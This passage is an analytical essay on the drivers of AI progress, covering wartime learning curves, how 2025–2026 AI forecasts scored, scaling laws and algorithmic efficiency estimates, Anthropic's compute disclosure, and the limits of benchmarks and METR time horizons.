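This equals *b* only if *a* is zero. With invented values of *a* = 3% a year, *b* = 0.2, *d* = 5% a year and *ε* = 1, the result is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. The researcher would conclude that each doubling of production cuts costs by 29%, when the true effect is 13%. If experience had no effect (*b* = 0), the researcher would still find an apparent reduction of 23% per doubling, because costs were falling anyway and lower prices were increasing sales.

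### War production as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War because the armed forces ordered weapons according to what the fighting required, so production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and fell, so production didn't simply increase with time. Ford was building 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling after production dropped, which suggests that the total built so far mattered more than the current rate.

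They combined three sets of data and estimated how much of the fall in costs went with experience and how much with the passage of time:

| Data | Fall in cost for each doubling of experience | Share of the total fall attributed to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed per unit: 152 monthly series, mostly for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
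| Contract prices by branch of the military | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and other technological progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Experience was therefore a driver of lower costs, but a forecaster who attributed the whole fall to it would have overestimated how much extra orders would reduce costs. On these estimates, halving the growth of experience would slow the fall in costs by 20% to 33%, rather than by half.

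The split between experience and time is approximate. The contract-price result is the weakest, since the effect of experience disappears when each branch is allowed its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly research data for individual products. Research grew quickly during the war, so their method may attribute some of its effect to experience and some to time. "Time" stands for all the causes of improvement that didn't depend on how many units a factory had built. The factories mostly made fixed designs, whereas many products that governments subsidise today change from year to year.

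Some studies of individual factories disagree about how much production experience improves productivity. Lafond and colleagues cite one that attributes much of the apparent learning in wartime shipbuilding to new equipment, and another in which productivity at a Boeing bomber plant stopped improving once production was cut. They didn't find that improvement stopped after production cuts in their own, much larger dataset.

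### How recent AI forecasts scored

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 forecasters were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

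| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
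| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except on Cybench. Based on the few dozen explanations forecasters gave, Epoch AI suspects that some relied on a feeling that Cybench was hard instead of extending the trend. Others thought developers would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny.

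The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous record of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting figure, the two- to threefold growth many people assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. The forecasters were also too confident. Those who gave a range were supposed to be 80% sure it contained the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, compared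 with 70% to 87% of those for the benchmarks.

Forecasts for 2026 did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that includes AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of its forecasts with what has happened since. Most members expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

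Todd, who is also on the panel, was more optimistic than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

An earlier tournament run by the institute gave similar results. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

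The errors were even larger for unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI models, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In this case FrontierMath was a better guide than people's reasons for discounting it.

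Although forecasters underestimated some developments, the AI Digest's respondents expected far more public concern than there was, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now.

### The scaling wall

In late 2024, news outlets reported that "scaling" had stopped working. Developers had been improving their models by using much more pretraining compute, but the gains were reportedly no longer large enough. Transformer describes two events in 2025 that seemed to confirm this. The very large GPT-4.5 disappointed people, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

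Limited chips and a less expensive way to improve models could also explain why the model was smaller. Each major GPT model had used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that such a run would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Developers had also found that training models to reason gave similar improvements for much less money.

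GPT-5's size was weak evidence about the returns to pretraining. A company will train a smaller model if it sees no benefit in a larger one, but also if it is short of chips or has found a cheaper alternative. GPT-4.5's disappointing performance was better evidence because it reflected what a larger model could do. But GPT-4.5 was only one model, and its developers might have used a poor training recipe.

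The reports may have been right that, for a year or so, pretraining was not the best use of additional compute. But many people also concluded from them that AI progress was about to slow down, which was wrong. They had treated pretraining compute as the only driver of progress, when it was one of four that Todd had listed in early 2025. The others, such as reinforcement learning, continued to improve the models.

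### Extrapolation, causal models and caution

It isn't clear whether forecasters who extrapolated trends did worse than those who used causal models, because nobody has compared the two approaches on the same questions and most forecasters mix them. The closest thing to a forecast from a causal model is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI speeds up its own development. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But it, too, greatly underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

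Detailed reasoning about what makes a task hard didn't reliably improve forecasts. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought 75% a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, because about three-quarters of its problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The result was 40.7%, because models didn't progress through the difficulty levels in order.

Simple extrapolation had its own difficulty, because the result depended on the starting score. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so the natural scale is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of problems solved. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that on such a curve a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Extending FrontierMath's 2025 progress on this scale for another nine months gives 91% for September 2026 if the year started at 2%, the record before o3,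 but only 61% if it started at 18.7%, the score Epoch AI later measured for o3. The actual score was 94%, close to the higher forecast, but a forecaster at the end of 2025 couldn't have known for certain which starting score to use.

Recent forecasting errors came more from caution than from confusion about causes. Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led him to choose values halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given what he knew, though knowing what had caused the speed-up would have helped him judge whether it would continue. But his mistake was to give an indicator too little weight, whereas AI forecasters are usually criticized for giving indicators too much.

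These scores can't show which causal views are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The scores also come from a single period of unusually fast progress, so the misses on mathematics, coding and revenue are not independent evidence that forecasters are too cautious. The same caution would have looked like good judgment if progress had returned to its earlier rate in 2025.

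## Does computing power drive AI progress?

Experiments leave little doubt that training a language model with more compute makes it better, so training compute is a driver of AI progress. How much of the past decade's progress it caused is far less certain, because methods and data improved over the same years, and some of the most important methods help mainly when a developer has a lot of compute.

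### Experiments that change only the compute

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues trained language models with widely different amounts of compute. They found that pretraining loss fell smoothly and predictably as compute rose. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind ran similar experiments in 2022. Researchers call the formulas that fit such results *scaling laws*, and a common form is

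loss = L₀ + a · C^(−α).

C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used, and *a* and α are constants that researchers estimate from the experiments.

Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining loss above L₀. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.093 for small modern models. At that value, ten times as much compute removes 19% of the loss above L₀, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much. Hoffmann's team found an exponent of 0.154, at which ten times as much compute removes 30% and halving the loss takes 90 times as much. The two teams used different text and split it into different units, so their exponents aren't directly comparable.

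These experiments are interventions because the researchers set the amount of compute themselves. Model size and the amount of text grow with compute, while the model's basic design, training method and text source stay the same. The researchers can therefore estimate P(loss | do(compute)) directly, without distortion from a common cause such as investment.

A developer with more compute has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more training text. The compute for a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it reads). For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team recommended about 5.5 times more parameters and 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute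 as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better, so a model's performance depends on how developers use compute as well as on how much they have.

### From one recipe to the whole field

A scaling law describes what a developer gains from more compute if nothing else changes. It doesn't show that compute explains why one company's model is better than another's, or why today's models are better than those of 2019. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives an example that compute clearly doesn't explain. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 while using about a tenth of their compute. The commenter found no method in the Gopher paper that obviously accounted for the difference.

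Researchers use effective compute to divide progress between compute and everything else. Effective compute is the product of compute C and algorithmic efficiency A, the same measure Cotra used. Efficiency is relative to an earlier recipe. If a 2023 recipe needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain result and a 2026 recipe needs 10^24, then A is 10 for the newer recipe, and its 10^24 FLOP are equivalent to 10^25 FLOP with the 2023 recipe.

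In 2024 Anson Ho and another group of researchers estimated A from hundreds of published language models. In simplified form, they replaced C in the scaling law with A × C and assumed that A grows at a steady rate *g*, so that A = e^(gt) after *t* years. Taking logarithms gives

log(loss − L₀) = log a − α · log C − α · g · t.

A regression estimates how much the loss falls with more compute, and how much it falls over time when compute is held constant. Dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on compute gives *g*, the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency grew an estimated 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore contributed about 62% of the growth in effective compute, and algorithmic progress about 38%.

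*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this method to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that measured inputs can't explain. "Algorithmic progress" is likewise the improvement that measured compute can't explain, so the estimate includes any errors in the compute figures.

The remainder also leaves out some of engineers' work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it takes a lot of engineering to keep chips busy as they become faster and companies connect more of them. Suppose a company uses the same share of its chips' theoretical speed as last year, while training much larger models. An outsider would see fast compute growth and no algorithmic progress, although the company couldn't have used the extra chips without new engineering methods.

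### When compute and good methods go together

The regression also assumes that, at any given time, companies with more compute don't have systematically better or worse methods than the rest. Parker Whitfill questioned this assumption in a 2025 note on selection bias.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that every laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year. At any time, large laboratories have ten times more compute than small ones, and their methods are twice as efficient. Ten times more compute then goes with 20 times more effective compute. The regression has no data on the quality of methods, so it credits the whole difference to compute and leaves too little for time. If *c* is the growth rate of compute and a 1% difference in compute between laboratories goes with a λ% difference in efficiency, the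 regression finds

estimated g = (g − λ·c) / (1 + λ).

Here λ is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30.

| Methods at laboratories with ten times more compute | Algorithmic progress that the regression finds (true value: threefold a year) |
|---|---|
| Twice as efficient | 1.7-fold a year |
| Equally efficient | 3-fold a year |
| Half as efficient | 8.7-fold a year |

The result in the last row could occur if laboratories with weaker methods buy more compute to keep up. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argues that correcting for this kind of bias may lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. If so, the real data are biased in the same direction as the last row, and the original estimate understated the contribution of compute.

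Ho and colleagues reduced the problem in 2025 by measuring the effect of compute only among models built to the same recipe. They assume that

capability = k · log C + b,

where *k* is the benefit of compute and *b* is the quality of the recipe. They had enough data on three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The models in a generation share their methods and data, so differences between them should come from compute. The researchers then applied the average *k* to other models and treated the capability that compute couldn't explain as the quality of the recipe.

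They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of six each year, but the range runs from no reduction to a 50-fold one, mainly because the three generations give different values of *k*. The table adds a calculation of compute's contribution. It assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of a range that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Models used to estimate *k* | k | Capability gained per year from compute | Capability gained per year from better recipes | Yearly fall in the compute requirement |
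|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

In each row the two contributions add up to between 0.56 and 0.58 points, close to the 0.55 points a year by which the best models have improved. The total is well established, but how much each contributes is not, and the three analysts who disagreed about compute were in the same position. Compute accounts for less than a third of the gain if the LLaMA 3.1 figure is right and more than half if the LLaMA 2 figure is. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

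Their method has two other weaknesses. All three values of *k* come from one company's models, and other companies' recipes may benefit more or less from compute. The method also assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

### Methods that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption while trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements they tested, such as better ways of adjusting a model's parameters during training, reduced the compute requirement by less than a factor of two.

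The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for three changes they couldn't easily test: better data (threefold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) and designs that use only part of a model for each token (twofold). This brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

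Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by comparing designs at different scales. The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all current language models. The leading design before it was the *LSTM*, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach's team trained models of both kinds with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design.

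The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation. If the loss above L₀ falls with exponent α₁ for the old design and a larger exponent α₂ for the new one, the saving from switching grows in proportion to

C^(1 − α₁/α₂).

If the exponents were 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the compute saving would grow as C^0.2, so it would about quadruple with every thousandfold increase in compute. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in exponent between a modern transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017, so those improvements save about the same percentage of compute at every scale.

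The move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's is also scale-dependent. The two recommendations give similar results in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's scaling law instead of measuring it. They then extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets:

| Change | Reduction in the compute requirement | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
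|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All of these together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the rest.

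The exact figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The curves begin at 10^16 FLOP, about a million times less than the budget in the table, so a small error in an exponent would change the result greatly. Few researchers have tried to make LSTMs work well at scale, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The calculation for model size also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. Still, when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. The transformer's advantage also grew in the experiments themselves, without any extrapolation.

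When a new method saves more compute at larger scales, how much credit it gets depends on whether the method or the additional compute comes first. Suppose that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of roughly 8 at a small scale and 352 at a large one. If a developer scales up before switching, the switch appears to produce the whole 352-fold gain. If the developer switches first, the switch appears to produce only an eightfold gain, and the other factor of 44 comes as compute grows. The final model is the same in both cases. An analyst who attributes the whole 352-fold gain to algorithmic progress therefore includes a large benefit that came only with more compute.

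The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use only part of the model for each token, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who uses an old design as the baseline could therefore measure steady algorithmic progress for years even if no one developed a new algorithm.

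### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han found that data accounted for most of the improvement. It gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from model design. Patel and Han combined different datasets with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. The earliest dataset contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest contained text from across the web, which its creators had filtered with a program trained to recognise useful pages.

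Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss, because it depends on the text as well as on the model. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated training runs to get more reliable averages.

This design can show whether new data help only with new model designs. If the two are independent, each score should be close to

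score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset.

That formula explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the gains from data and model design were mostly independent. Patel and Han could therefore estimate them separately, without the ordering problem that arises when gains depend on scale. The finding is also unusually good evidence that data drive progress, because the researchers changed the dataset while keeping the compute and the recipe the same.

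However, the result applies to small models. The two gains multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Patel and Han's experiments are too small to show how much faster progress was for the largest models.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They argue that its main benefit was to let developers use far more compute, by preventing failures that occur when models, datasets and computer clusters become very large. An experiment with small models would miss almost all of that benefit.

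Data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. A developer who filters very strictly has less text and must repeat it many times during training, which gives worse results than using more text of lower average quality. So the relative importance of data and model design could be quite different for large models, where the answer matters most.

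The size of the data effect is disputed even for smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues put it at no more than threefold, because most of the older web datasets in a large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The creators of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that recent datasets may have a larger effect, citing Patel and Han.

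### Did growing compute produce these methods?

If most algorithmic progress needed growing compute, it might seem that progress in methods would nearly stop without it. Cunningham and colleagues explain how this could happen. The usual assumption is that

capability = A × C,

so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative,

capability = min(A, C) × C,

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that C stays at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 increases capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 achieves nothing, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of the better algorithm.

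But the same researchers suggest another reason why past methods worked best at large scale. Developers expected more compute each year, so they looked for methods that would make good use of it and had little reason to look for ones that would get the most from a fixed amount. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found other methods, as university researchers with few chips already try to do. Economists use the term *directed technical change* for this tendency to direct research towards whatever is becoming plentiful or valuable.

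This would make growing compute a cause of the type of progress that occurred, but not a requirement for progress. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't test this idea, because they include only methods that researchers developed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. So developers can make rapid progress towards a fixed and fairly modest target. However, some of the methods behind that fall may have come from research on much larger models.

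Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale-dependence may distort companies' own estimates less than historical ones. In one of his hypothetical examples, a new method reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who waits until compute has grown and then credits the method with the fourfold saving will overstate the progress that was possible with the original compute.

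A company that compares its recipes every year will make a smaller error. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 recipe would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new recipe looks about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company can also use the new recipe to train a smaller model with the 2025 compute budget. If the old recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the new recipe is 2.5 times as efficient.

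Older methods such as the transformer don't distort this comparison, because both recipes contain them. But if someone multiplied the yearly figures together, even the error in Davidson's example would grow to about 18-fold after ten years. Davidson is also guessing how companies make their estimates, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. The answer matters for forecasts of a compute slowdown, because a slowdown would hurt a company much less if its methods kept improving at a fixed budget.

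### How much compute Anthropic used

The strongest recent claim that algorithms drive progress comes from Anthropic, which trains leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high.

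backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, recalls an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26.

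The disclosure is consistent with an earlier statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Anthropic didn't consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model and had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training it. The company said then that future models would be much bigger.

The 10^26-operation limit is surprisingly low. Judging by the hundredfold steps between major GPT models, GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations to train in or before early 2023. A 2026 Claude model below the limit therefore used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Had training compute grown four- to fivefold a year, it would have reached 64 to 125 times GPT-4's level after three years. Capability still rose quickly, so much of the gain in these models must have come from something other than larger training runs.

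The disclosure also affects estimates that rely on outsiders' compute figures. In Ho and colleagues' formula, overestimating a model's compute makes its recipe look worse than it is. With their average *k* of 0.168, a threefold overestimate lowers *b* by 0.168 × log 3, or 0.18 points. That is more than seven months of algorithmic progress at their estimated rate. If outsiders have overestimated recent models' compute more than that of older models, estimates of recent algorithmic progress based on their figures are too low.

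Kaplan's evidence also has limits. Anthropic has given an upper limit for most models, not a figure for each, so outsiders cannot precisely divide the gains between compute and algorithmic progress. Anthropic also chose the size of its training runs, perhaps because better methods made larger ones unnecessary, so the case is not a natural experiment. "Algorithmic progress" may include better data and reinforcement learning as well as improved model designs.

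His claim is nevertheless compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, because he describes what contributed most to the *growth* in capability, while their experiments concern the *level* of compute a method needs. A budget of 10^26 FLOP is thousands of times larger than the one to which they extrapolated. Anthropic's methods might work much less well at a small fraction of the company's current compute, even if they haven't needed much more of it lately.

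### Compute for experiments

A company's final training runs use only part of its compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final runs in 2024, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Anthropic could therefore keep its final runs fairly small while using far more compute to discover the methods that made them effective.

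Anthropic's total compute spending has grown fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about a 90-fold increase at an annual rate. The total doesn't show how much went to research, since Anthropic also needs compute to run its models for customers. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

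To the extent that new methods depend on such experiments, the usual division between compute and algorithms understates compute's contribution. One reason to expect this dependence is that some methods help only at a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests. A company without enough compute might therefore reject a valuable method.

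Evidence on the size of the effect is mostly indirect. Cunningham and colleagues use economic theory to argue that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget indicates how much research effort would rise with more of that input. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes to researchers' salaries. If the rest paid for compute, 1% more compute would raise research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more staff would raise it by about 0.33%. These figures depend on companies' judgment of the value of compute, which may be wrong. The cost estimate also doesn't separate experiments from final training runs.

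Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily companies can replace experimental compute with researchers by examining what happened as the relative cost of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare how much progress the teams make. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

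## Do benchmark trends show what drives progress?

Benchmark trends show how fast AI models have improved at particular tasks, but not why. A benchmark score depends on what the model can do in general, whether its developer trained it for similar tasks, and how the testers designed and graded the test. A change in any of these can raise the score.

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from open-source software projects, where programmers wrote the task descriptions and automatic tests for each other. In a review of coding evaluations, OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution, so a model that solves the problem another way fails. Correcting those tests would raise scores without any model having improved.

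### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Combining many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, reduces the effect of any one faulty test. In Ho and colleagues' method, capabilities and difficulties have no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores depend on the gaps between capabilities and difficulties, so adding 10 to all of them would not change the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark.

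As a result, only the differences in capability between models are meaningful, and a model with a capability of 2 isn't twice as capable as one with a capability of 1. In Ho and colleagues' original units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Even the differences depend on the assumption that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is not really true. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different skills. If so, the ranking depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes, and adding more coding tests would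 probably favour Anthropic.

### What a time horizon measures

The time horizon has a more familiar unit, but people misread it more easily. To estimate it, METR fits a curve for each AI agent, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve has the form

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon for 80% success is shorter by a factor of e^(1.39/β). If β were 0.86, a value invented for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours.

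A ten-hour horizon describes a model's success on METR's own tasks, most of which are software problems that a program can grade. It doesn't mean the model can do half of the ten-hour tasks in an engineer's job. It also doesn't mean the model works for ten hours, since models are often much faster than people.

The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest and had to estimate the rest. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved many of the hardest tasks, leaving few that were clearly too difficult for the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports its estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the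 newsletter Understanding AI.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took account of people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could have moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. But the slope would also be wrong if METR recruited better programmers for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether it had.

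The choice of curve also matters. METR published an analysis of such modelling choices in March 2026. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up as they crossed this range and slow down afterwards.

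The measure may stop making sense for very long tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, points out that people usually divide a year-long software project into smaller jobs for several people rather than doing it as one continuous task. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead.

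### Training for the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score without improving the model equally at everything else. One way is to use knowledge of the benchmark's tasks when preparing the model, which Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called *training on the test task* in 2024. For example, a developer might include more school mathematics in the training data because popular benchmarks test it. This isn't cheating, because the model doesn't see the actual test questions.

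One study compared more than 50 models on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Models released after November 2023 did better than older models trained with the same amount of compute. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

Training on the test task complicates estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues attribute any capability that compute can't explain to a model's recipe, so their estimate would include gains from this training. Those gains are real, since a model trained on more mathematics gets better at mathematics. But a forecaster who mistook them for a general improvement in efficiency would expect similar gains on untested skills.

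A more recent experiment shows how narrow such gains can be. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They trained versions of the same model with different amounts of data from the site. On a test made from similar conversations, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training data. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

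Nobody knows how much of the recent progress on benchmarks reflects general improvement. The online review *AI in 2025* divides apparent progress into general improvement, test questions that leaked into training data, training aimed at benchmarks, and reinforcement learning (RL) on a narrow set of useful tasks. It guesses 25% for each, "with low confidence", and benchmark scores alone couldn't rule out that split.

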